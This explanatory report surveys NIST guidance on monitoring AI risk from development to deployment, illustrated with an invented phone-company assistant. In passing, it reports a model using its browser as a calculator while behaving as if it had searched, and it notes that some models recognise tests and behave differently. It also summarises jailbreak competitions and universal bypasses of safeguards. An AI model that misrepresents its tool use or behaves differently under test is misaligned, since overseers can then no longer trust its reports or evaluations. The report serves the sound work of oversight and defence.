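# Monitoring AI risk from development through deployment: NIST's guidance and what a single scheme would involve

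## What does it mean to monitor the risk of an AI system?

Monitoring the risk of an AI system means repeatedly measuring, over the system's life, how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, so that somebody notices when either changes. A *system* includes the *model*, which is the trained network itself, and the software, tools, safeguards and people around it. The public deals with systems, and what can go wrong depends on the surrounding parts as much as on the model.

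In the United States, much of the guidance on monitoring AI risk comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Its traditional work is measurement, including calibrating instruments, supplying reference materials and keeping official time. NIST's AI guidance is spread over many documents, some about models in training and others about systems already in use. Joining the two kinds of guidance is hard, mostly because different organisations hold the relevant facts at different times.

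### Voluntary guidance with legal side effects

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write a framework for managing AI risk. NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023 as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size, in any sector.

Companies doing business in Texas have a legal reason to follow NIST's guidance, though no federal law requires it. Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties against companies. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists several defences. One protects a defendant that substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework for systems that produce text, images and the like, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework.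 Another protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, which gives companies a reason to look for their own faults.

Government purchasing is a second route. NIST has announced an agreement between its AI centre and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement.

That centre has changed its name twice. In mid-2025 NIST (2025) presented the Commerce Secretary's plan to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change fits *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super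 Intelligence”* (2026), federal agencies are to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, while statutes and earlier documents keep the old term. For now the new term covers whatever the old legal definition covered, which is roughly any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. In NIST's recent titles, therefore, "super intelligence" does not refer specifically to machines far cleverer than people, as "superintelligence" often does elsewhere.

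NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact within the US government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It is now less clear who directs the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

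### One assistant from planning to retirement

Most AI systems have nothing to do with weapons research. Suppose a phone company wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about bills, outages and contracts. It buys access to a model from a *developer*, the firm that trained the model, and does no training itself. The phone company becomes a *deployer* when it puts the system into use.

In planning, the phone company decides that the assistant may answer questions, look up a bill, and grant a credit of up to $20. The company knows its customers, their usual complaints, and which careless promises would cost money. The developer knows almost none of this. NIST notes that developers "often will not have information about how the system may be used".

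The developer handles training, and for a purchased model most of it is over before the phone company starts planning. The developer knows what data the model was trained on, how test scores changed during training, and which odd behaviours its staff saw and tried to remove. The phone company gets a summary, perhaps with a page of scores.

Testing then happens twice. The developer tests the model in general, for instance on whether it will help someone write malicious software. The phone company tests the whole system on its own tariffs and difficult customers. Each keeps its own results. NIST warns that the two may use risk measures that do not match, and that the developer may not be open about how it arrived at its own.

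After release, the phone company knows more than the developer about how the assistant is working, because it holds the conversations, complaints and refund records. Depending on the contract, the developer may see requests reaching its servers, but it does not see that a customer paid the wrong amount a week later. Both firms will miss some harms, since a customer who followed bad advice may never complain and a fraud victim may never have spoken to the assistant. NIST likewise notes, in discussing how to measure effects on a population, that the people harmed are not always direct users.

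The developer may replace the model with a newer version, and the phone company may rewrite the assistant's instructions or connect it to another database. Each firm knows about its own change but can easily miss the other's. If complaints rise in the following week, finding the cause requires both firms' change logs.

A good deal of evidence disappears when an AI system is retired. Once the developer withdraws the old model, nobody can rerun an old failure to see why it happened. If the phone company also deletes its logs, it has no history to draw on for the next assistant, even if that assistant has the same customers and faces the same fraudsters.

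### Risk, and why it moves when the model does not

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but does not say how to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply them, and invented figures for the assistant illustrate the result.

Suppose the assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month. It misstates a bill in 1 of every 500, at an average cost of $5, which comes to 400 errors and $2,000 a month. In 1 of every 100,000, an impostor successfully poses as someone else. That happens twice a month, and because the assistant can give away at most a $20 credit each time, the monthly loss is at most $40. On these figures, the company should worry more about billing errors than about impostors.

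Now freeze the model, so that not one number inside it changes, and let the surroundings move.

- **New users.** The company opens the assistant to customers who write in a second language, in which it misstates 1 bill in 100. They come to make up a quarter of an unchanged total. The overall error rate goes from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250, and the monthly cost from $2,000 to $4,000, though the assistant is no worse with either group than before.
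- **New tools.** The company lets the assistant move a phone number to a new SIM card. Impostors still succeed twice a month, but each can now receive the victim's bank codes by text message. At $20,000 a case, the loss goes from $40 to $40,000 a month.
- **New attackers.** Somebody posts a script that works. Impostors now succeed in 1 conversation out of 10,000, which makes 20 cases and $400,000 a month.

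The new users and attackers changed how likely harm was, and the new tool changed how severe it could be. Testing the model alone would not have revealed either change. *Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier measurements less valid. The risk can drift even if the model stays the same. NIST allows for this when it notes that some risks may be latent at one moment and grow later.

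A *risk level* is therefore how likely a harm is, and how bad it would be, when a particular system is used for a particular job at a particular time. The statement "the model is low-risk" is incomplete without the use and the date.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can give the same result for four hundred small billing errors a month and one ruinous failure every ten years, even though a company might survive only the first. NIST expressly leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, meaning how much of either risk to accept, subject to any law that applies. Real figures are also far less exact than those above, because a company seldom knows how many impostors fooled it. NIST cautions that failing to measure a risk properly does not show that the risk is either low or high.

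### Monitoring and its neighbours

Monitoring shares staff, tools and data with evaluation, auditing and incident response, and people often use the words loosely.

An *evaluation* is a planned test under chosen conditions. Before launch, the phone company writes 500 sample conversations, runs them and counts the mistakes. *Monitoring* is measurement repeated over time in order to notice change. If the company reruns the same 500 conversations every Monday and plots the results, its evaluation becomes part of its monitoring. The company can also monitor without a test, by counting how many customers come back about the same bill within a week. This takes little effort and draws on real use. An *indicator* is a measurable quantity, like this count, that is used as a sign of risk. A *threshold* is a value of the indicator, set in advance, at which somebody must take a stated action, such as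 having staff read a sample of the conversations.

In an *audit*, someone independent of the team that did the work checks whether the records are sound and whether people followed the rules. An auditor might ask in November whether the logs are complete, and what staff did in June when the rate of repeat complaints crossed its threshold. Without monitoring records, the auditor would have little to check. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which announced NIST AI 800-4, a study of the difficulties of monitoring deployed systems, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among its open questions.

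*Incident response* is what an organisation does when the system causes harm or acts outside its limits. When monitoring shows that number transfers have jumped, the phone company responds by switching off the transfer tool, saving the logs and giving customers their numbers back. Monitoring and incident response overlap in practice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides incident management into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report) and puts monitoring under "detect". But a company that watches only for incidents will miss slower changes, such as the doubling of billing errors above, which contains no single event that anyone would call an incident.

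### What "consolidated" would mean

Consolidated monitoring has one list of risks, one set of indicators and one record, all kept from development to retirement.

With a single list of risks, the developer's testers and the phone company's fraud team both use the same entry for "an impostor takes over a customer's account". Sharing one set of indicators means they also agree on what counts as a successful impersonation. Otherwise, the developer could report that 0.3 per cent of its test attacks succeeded and the phone company could report two complaints, and nobody could tell whether the figures agree. The record is a dated history of model versions, tools, safeguards, readings and decisions, so someone who finds a jump in the readings in August can look up what changed in July.

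The two firms need a common structure for their information, so that a fact held by one can be matched with a fact held by the other. They don't have to reduce all risks to a single score, and no one organisation has to see everything. The phone company has to protect its customers' privacy, and NIST recognises that firms need to safeguard proprietary information.

No NIST document published up to early December 2026 appears to set out a single scheme for monitoring AI risk from development through deployment. The AI RMF comes closest because NIST wants risk management to start with planning and design and continue throughout a system's life. But NIST leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgment, so two organisations can both follow the framework and produce records that nobody can compare. The framework is being revised, according to a notice on the web version of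 its risk chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023). NIST AI 800-4 covers the period after release, and in announcing it NIST called AI monitoring "a vast and fragmented space". The October 2026 incident practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, though NIST, NSA and CISA say they may also suit deployers.

The newest items on NIST's list of AI news do not fill the gap either. One is a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on evaluating "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives people attempting a task. Another, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), is a bulletin of 2 November about a workshop with more than 400 participants. It still lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

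## Why is testing before release not enough?

AI systems need monitoring after launch because even thorough testing beforehand cannot settle how risky they are. A model can answer the same request differently on different occasions, people use systems in ways the testers did not try, systems change after launch, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Better testing would fix much of the first two problems but can do less about the last two.

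### The same question, asked again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so identical requests can get different answers. A test that uses each question only once measures average performance, but not how much the model's answers to the same question vary.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer questions correctly. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four that require the same reasoning but differ in names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if asked each question in a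 family four times. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent.

Randomness accounts for only part of the drop. When the wording stays fixed and a model must answer correctly four times out of four, the five models score between 93.8 and 97.5 per cent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the sixteen-answer measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only on some runs. Running each question once would catch those that a model always gets wrong, if the tester included them, but a question it gets wrong one time in six would pass such a test five times out of six.

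The benchmark probably overstates how often ordinary use goes wrong, because it includes only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong. Mistakes such as miscounting mugs are also harmless. But small error rates compound when a system has to be right repeatedly. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the sixteen-answer measure. If a phone company's assistant answers the same billing question thousands of times a month, it will give some customers wrong answers even if testers saw none.

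### Testers and users behave differently

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from medicine, an experiment that randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, naming conditions that might explain the symptoms and choosing what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

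When the researchers gave the scenarios straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was worse than the group without a model. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3 per cent of the time, and the people using them less than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the group without a model.

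During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases, partly because users left things out. Of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with an incomplete description. Many users also left a model's correct suggestion out of their final answer. Testing the models with exam questions on the same conditions did little to predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while the people using it scored below 20. The researchers also tried simulated patients, played by another model, but these did better than real people and predicted their results only weakly.

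The participants were acting out scenarios, not actually ill, and all three models are now old, so the gap may be a different size today. But the models' age has less to do with why the gap exists. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) traces part of it to the tests' assumption that a user sends one clear, complete request and then follows the advice perfectly.

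Scripted tests can also make a system look worse than it is. In the pilot of its ARIA programme, which assesses AI's risks and impacts, NIST (2025) gave three applications example risk scores from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). A travel planner scored 0.72 on scripted prompts and 2.36 when people used it in realistic settings. The score of a television guide that was supposed to avoid spoilers also rose, from 2.29 to 4.29, but a meal planner's fell from 6.30 to 2.80. The scripts contained only three to eight prompts each, so the exact figures deserve little weight. If the pattern holds, though, a deployer cannot correct a test score just by adding a safety margin, because the score may be too high or too low.

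Only firms with many users can check pre-release tests against real use at scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared two kinds of pre-release test. One used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other simulated the release by taking real conversations with the previous model, cutting each off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply.

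In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content in real use changed at least 1.5-fold. The hard prompts predicted the direction of change in 7 of them, about as well as guessing, and the simulation in 12. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for instance, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent, while such failures in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

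The simulation also made large errors. It forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments. The simulation also did not clearly beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Some models can also recognise a test and may then behave differently, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

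### The system changes after the test

A system can get worse even when nobody retrains the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, made its coding assistant worse in March and April 2026 by changing the software around the model. First it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. Three weeks later, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour, which made the assistant seem forgetful. Then a new instruction to keep answers short made its coding worse.

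Anthropic had tested the brevity instruction for several weeks and seen no decline. Its internal tests also failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting, and the company credits those reports with leading it to the faults. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop, and withdrew the instruction. So a test could detect that problem, but Anthropic ran it only after customers had complained.

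A model's behaviour can also improve after release. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared results for ChatGPT-5 from mid-August, shortly after its launch, with results from early October under the same model name. In August harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one, and by October the ratio had reversed. An older model, ChatGPT-4o, scored about the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that the difference came from the testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a provider can attach the same name to an updated version, so the name is weak evidence that the model was the same on both dates.

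Customers have trouble finding out when that happens. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose about changes. All nine use dated or numbered versions, and seven publish numerical safety measurements. Only two list which dated version each general name currently refers to. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model now answering requests is the one the company tested. The study used public documents and ordinary access, so a large customer may learn more under a private contract. Without such a contract, the phone company cannot be sure that the developer's test scores apply to the model its customers are now using.

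Users and the wider world change too. Williams and colleagues found in OpenAI's data that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one release than between releases. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time, so users were not the only cause. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) similarly reports that, in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, each chatbot's ratings of presidential actions differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Unannounced updates might explain this, but so might the news, which the chatbots could look up.

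### Attackers adapt

Once a system is public, attackers can study it and keep trying. NIST's AI centre saw the effect of this with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. It resisted the attacks from earlier tests much better than its predecessor had, but attacks that the testers developed specifically for it succeeded far more often. A test made up of earlier attacks therefore mostly measures whether the developer has dealt with them.

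Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, gives a mathematical argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. He builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every truth in mathematics. He treats safeguards as a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.

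1. If prompts can be of any length, a company's policy forbids infinitely many of them.
2. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, shortest first, until the checker confirms one, and then outputs that prompt.
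4. The search program has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For large *n* this makes it much shorter than *n*. But it outputs a prompt that, according to the statement, no program so short can output.
5. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, although it is true.

Vassilev concludes that no policy will stop every hostile prompt. He extends the theorem to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt but still allow far more prompts than anyone could test.

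Vassilev's conclusion goes further than his formal result. The checker cannot confirm a particular fact about how short a program could output the prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that fact. A filter that refused every request would stop every attack, though it would be useless. The impossibility must therefore also depend on the system having to answer legitimate requests, and on how hard it is to tell them apart from attacks in ordinary language. Vassilev discusses the ambiguity of language at length but does not use it in the proof.

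Experience supports his conclusion better. In a public competition that NIST's AI centre helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way round the safeguards of every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

When NIST announced the proof on 9 June 2026, it set out Vassilev's three-part practical response. Standing "red teams", whose job is to attack the system, should look for weaknesses before outsiders find them. Developers should keep updating the safeguards to address any weaknesses found. Organisations should also plan for successful attacks, so that they can limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

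This is sensible advice, and the theorem supports the part about never regarding the work as finished. But even in its strongest form, the theorem shows only that a breaking prompt exists. It doesn't estimate how often somebody will find one or how much effort the search will take, and both can change enormously while the theorem remains true. AISI found that its experts needed 40 times as long to get round the safeguards against biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours. Both models could be broken, but an attacker with only an hour would have failed against the newer one.

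The theorem also doesn't specify how often to check a system. That depends mostly on how fast losses build up. In the invented example of the phone company, a published script raised successful impersonations from 2 to 20 a month at $20,000 each, adding about $12,000 a day in losses. With a monthly check, the script would run for 15 days on average before anyone noticed, and the company would lose about $180,000. A weekly check would reduce that to about $42,000. If the assistant could give away no more than a $20 credit, the same script would add only $12 a day, and a monthly check would be enough. These estimates assume that a check always detects the script, but a few extra cases can be hard to tell from chance. Limiting what a successful attacker can take may therefore reduce losses more than checking more often.

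### Why test first anyway

Before a new system is released, there is no real-world use to monitor, so tests are the only evidence anyone can have about it before it puts people at risk. For some harms, such as the creation of a biological weapon, testing is the only acceptable approach because nobody should plan to learn from the first case. A company can learn from less serious failures, such as misstated bills, after they occur.

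Better tests would also close part of the gap. Testers can ask each question several times. They can watch real people use the system before launch, as Bean and colleagues recommend for medical assistants. They can also replay real conversations. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that this would have exposed the calculator habit before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

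Tests before release also provide a baseline for later measurements. If 3 per cent of an assistant's answers are wrong in June, nobody can tell whether it has got worse without an earlier figure measured the same way. OpenAI's researchers settled on a method of measurement, made their forecasts, and then applied the same method to real traffic. They were able to find the 21-fold error because they had a forecast to compare with the result.

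Developers can rerun the same tests after every change. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to its coding assistant's instructions. The phone company may never hear about the developer's changes, so it also has to rerun its own tests on a fixed schedule.

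## What does NIST's guidance already ask for?

NIST already asks organisations to monitor AI systems throughout their lives, but it rarely specifies what to measure, how often to measure it or which results should lead to action. Most of its requests are in *AI RMF Core* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework, the AI RMF. The chapter has four parts, called functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's purpose, surroundings and possible harms, Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the results. Each function consists of numbered outcomes, such as Measure 2.4, each describing in a sentence or two what should be true of a well-run organisation.

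Organisations can choose which outcomes to pursue, and NIST tells them not to treat the list as a checklist. Once they have some governance in place, they can work through the functions in any order. An online Playbook lists suggested actions for each outcome, which are also optional.

### The framework's monitoring provisions

Twelve outcomes are directly relevant to monitoring. The invented phone company, which bought a model and built a customer assistant on it, can illustrate them.

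Under Govern 1.5, an organisation decides how it will monitor and review its risk management, who is responsible, and how often the review takes place. At the phone company, a director might go through the assistant's risk records every quarter to check the company's own process and its results. Govern 1.5 does not cover how often staff should check the assistant itself.

Under Measure 1.1, the company chooses metrics for the risks it listed under Map, starting with the most significant. It also documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. The phone company could count repeat complaints about the same bill, but it would have to record that it cannot count fraud victims who never get in touch. Without that record, a later reader may take a missing figure to mean that there was no problem.

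Measure 2.4 is the plainest request to monitor a live system. The behaviour and functionality of the system and its components, as the organisation identified them under Map, "are monitored when in production". The phone company would watch the model, the billing database and any output filter, as well as the assistant as a whole. But NIST does not specify what to watch for, and if someone connects a new tool without adding it to the list of components, nobody may be watching it. NIST also does not specify who does the monitoring, because it writes this outcome, like nearly all the others, in the passive. When one firm runs the model and another runs the assistant, each can assume that the other is doing the monitoring.

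For Measure 3.1, the company needs people, methods and records for regularly identifying and tracking risks, including unexpected ones. One way is to compare the assistant's actual performance with what the company intended. Measure 3.2 covers risks that are hard to assess or have no usable metric yet. It is the weakest of the twelve because the organisation only has to have considered ways of tracking these risks. The phone company might have its fraud staff read fifty conversations a month, but it would also meet the measure if it considered doing this and decided against it.

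To meet Measure 3.3, the company must both give users and other affected people a way to report problems and appeal against the system's decisions, and use their reports to evaluate the system. For example, if customers keep reporting that the assistant misreads one tariff, the company should add questions about that tariff to its tests.

Under Manage 2.4, the company needs a working way to replace, disconnect or deactivate a system whose performance or results do not fit its intended use, and the people responsible have to know that this is their job. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on this function, comes closest to describing thresholds. It suggests that organisations identify and regularly review the thresholds at which they would bypass or deactivate a system, plan for a backup, preserve evidence, and set conditions for bringing the system back. NIST gives no values, so the phone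 company would have to decide whether three or ten fraudulent number transfers in a week should shut down the transfer tool.

Because the phone company bought its model, it also has to watch its supplier. Manage 3.1 covers the risks and benefits of third-party resources in general. NIST suggests looking for warning signs such as an irregular release schedule, thin documentation and incomplete records of software changes. Manage 3.2 covers pre-trained models, and NIST suggests listing them in the organisation's inventory and monitoring their performance independently and continually. This is hard for a customer to do. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine providers published enough for an outsider to verify which model was answering requests. Unless its contract gives it more information, the phone company can monitor the model only from outside, by sending it questions and judging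 the answers.

The remaining outcomes cover what happens after release. Under Manage 4.1, the broadest, the organisation carries out a monitoring plan that covers feedback from users, appeals and overrides, incident response, recovery, changes to the system and its retirement. NIST suggests red-team exercises "at a prescribed cadence" but does not specify how often. Under Manage 4.2, the organisation builds measurable improvements into its updates and regularly consults people with an interest in the system. For example, if the phone company rewrites the assistant's instructions to reduce billing errors, it should be able to tell whether the error rate fell.

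Under Manage 4.3, a company should tell people, including affected communities, when something goes wrong, and should follow and document a process for tracking errors and recovering from them. The guidance for this outcome contains no definition of an incident and no deadline, so if a company waited a year to tell its customers, it would be hard to prove that the company had not achieved the outcome.

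NIST is revising the framework, partly to carry out an instruction in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the instruction was to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of the twelve monitoring outcomes mentions those subjects, so that instruction alone would not change them. NIST appears not to have published a revised text by early December 2026.

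### Why the stage of life matters

NIST notes in its framework's chapter on framing risk that measuring a risk early may give a different result from measuring it later. It adds that a developer who offers a pre-trained model may see the risk differently from a deployer who uses the model for a particular job.

In its introduction to the Map function, NIST attributes the difficulty to how organisations divide the work. People in charge of one stage often cannot fully see or control the others. Early decisions about a system's purpose can change how it behaves, and later conditions, such as who uses it, can change its effects. What happens at one stage can therefore undermine good intentions at another.

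Suppose the developer trains its model to be generous in disputes because testers preferred friendlier answers. This does no harm until the phone company connects the model to a tool that grants credits. Neither company knew about the other's decision, so neither had reason to measure how often the assistant gives money away.

The two firms could avoid this by exchanging information, and NIST partly asks them to. Under Manage 1.4, an organisation documents the risks that remain for buyers and end users of its system. In the Playbook, NIST suggests also disclosing those risks to buyers, along with known limitations and requirements for safe operation. Under Manage 4.3, a deployer tells "relevant AI actors" about incidents, and it could count the developer among them. But NIST has not specified a format, timetable or minimum content for either exchange.

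NIST has begun work on a format for describing datasets and models. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) is an extended outline of a possible standard and includes a template. NIST took comments on it until 17 October 2025 for use in a first public draft. A common template would make it easier for a deployer to compare suppliers, but the descriptions would help with monitoring only if developers updated them whenever they changed their models.

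### What the later documents add

The Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, lists suggested actions under the framework's numbered outcomes. NIST issued the final version on 26 July 2024, according to *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The suggested actions include setting specific criteria for deactivating a generative system and keeping a history of its tests. The profile is more concrete than the framework but leaves the criteria to each organisation.

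NIST's draft on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), gives more guidance on development. It comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the NIST centre that is now CAISI. The draft is mainly for the firms that first develop powerful general-purpose models. It covers deliberate use of these models to cause serious harm, for instance by building weapons, attacking computer networks or making sexual images of children, but it doesn't cover accidents.

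Under this draft, the developer starts before the model exists, by forecasting what it will be able to do based on similar models already in use. The developer then describes who might misuse the model, which tasks they would have to complete and what harm would follow, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. It tests for dangerous capabilities during training, after training and again once the model is part of a larger system. If the forecast was uncertain, the institute suggests testing more often. The developer runs quick automated tests first, then slower, more precise ones if the results are unclear or point to a risk.

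After release, the developer looks for misuse in real traffic, mostly with automated tools, and people check what the tools find. The developer tests those tools with red teams and uses what it learns to adjust its safeguards and its plans for later models. The institute also suggests comparing past risk assessments with the actual effects of similar models. These steps connect development and deployment more closely than the AI RMF does, because evidence from use can correct an estimate made before release. But they cover only one kind of risk, largely from the developer's side.

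The draft also introduces a *margin of safety*, a buffer between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk it expects in the real world. Attackers keep learning after release, so the true risk may be higher than it appeared in tests. The institute recommends a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, but does not say how large it should be. That is a serious omission, since even a tenfold margin would not have covered OpenAI's 21-fold error about the calculator habit, although that habit was harmless.

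NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-1. The second draft was open for comment until 15 March 2025, and *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of regulation, lists the comments as in processing since that date. One reason for the delay may be that the draft relies partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, within days of the draft's release.

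AI 800-2 is about *automated benchmarks*, which are sets of test questions that a computer can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes three groups of practices: choosing the goal and the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is for deployers as well as developers.

AI 800-2 could help the phone company rerun its tests the same way each time, but NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. NIST published the first draft on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The July testing guide by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, still linked to that draft, and there appears to be no final version.

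NIST's cybersecurity work includes two further projects. One is the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that the profile adds AI-specific priorities to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework without replacing it. NIST took comments on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026.

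The other project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI. A *control* is a safeguard or procedure, such as keeping an inventory of equipment, and an *overlay* is a selection of controls that NIST has adjusted for a particular kind of system. The AI overlays were still in preparation at the start of 2026, and NIST planned to give an update on them at a workshop on 14 January. Overlays could help with monitoring by filling in details that the general catalogue leaves blank. However, they would deal with security, so they would not cover other kinds of failure, such as a misread phone bill.

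Besides NIST AI 800-4 and the October 2026 incident practices by NIST, NSA and CISA, NIST (2026) has released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, SP 2400-102. The draft came out on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. If a developer and a deployer both used its terms, they could at least record the same attack under the same name.

### NIST's older model of continuous monitoring

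NIST had a more definite model of monitoring long before the AI RMF. Its *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-137), published in 2011, is about keeping computer systems secure. NIST uses "continuous" to mean often enough to support decisions about risk, and points out that data collection always happens at intervals, however short.

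Radack (2011), in *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security*, summarised the process for NIST in six steps:

1. Define a strategy that reflects how much risk the organisation will accept and takes account of its equipment, its weaknesses and the threats it faces.
2. Establish a programme by choosing metrics and deciding how often to read them and how often to assess the controls.
3. Collect the data, automatically where possible.
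4. Analyse the data and report the findings.
5. Respond by reducing, accepting, avoiding or transferring the risk.
6. Review the programme and update it.

Control CA-7 in the SP 800-53 catalogue covers the same ground, but leaves blanks that any organisation applying it must fill in. As reprinted in *CA-7 Continuous Monitoring*, it has blanks for the metrics, how often to monitor them, how often to assess the controls and who receives the reports. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7* notes that different controls may need different frequencies. Federal agencies also have a legal minimum, because the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required them to assess their controls at least once a year.

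The model is still in use. NIST (2026) covered strategy and roles for continuous monitoring in a draft security handbook for executives. It took comments on the draft until 4 December.

Much of NIST's guidance works for AI. The phone company can define a strategy, fill in the blanks in CA-7, decide who gets the reports and revise the programme as it learns. It can also monitor the assistant's configuration as it would any other system's, by recording the model version, instructions, filter settings and connected tools. This record would have shown the new number-transfer tool on the day someone connected it, before any impostor used it. The version name is less reliable, because a provider may change the model without changing its name.

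Difficulties arise when the company measures behaviour. NIST illustrates the older approach with an inventory of a computer system's components. Staff check the inventory and, if it is inaccurate, look for the cause, such as someone ignoring the procedure for connecting equipment to the network. They then correct the process and may assess related controls across the organisation.

That works because there is a right answer to compare with. A device is either on the list or not, and a second check a minute later should give the same result. The phone company has no list of every correct reply its assistant could give. It can only sample conversations, and somebody has to establish the *ground truth*, the correct answer to judge each reply against. Two samples may differ by chance even if nothing has changed, so the analysis step becomes a statistical problem.

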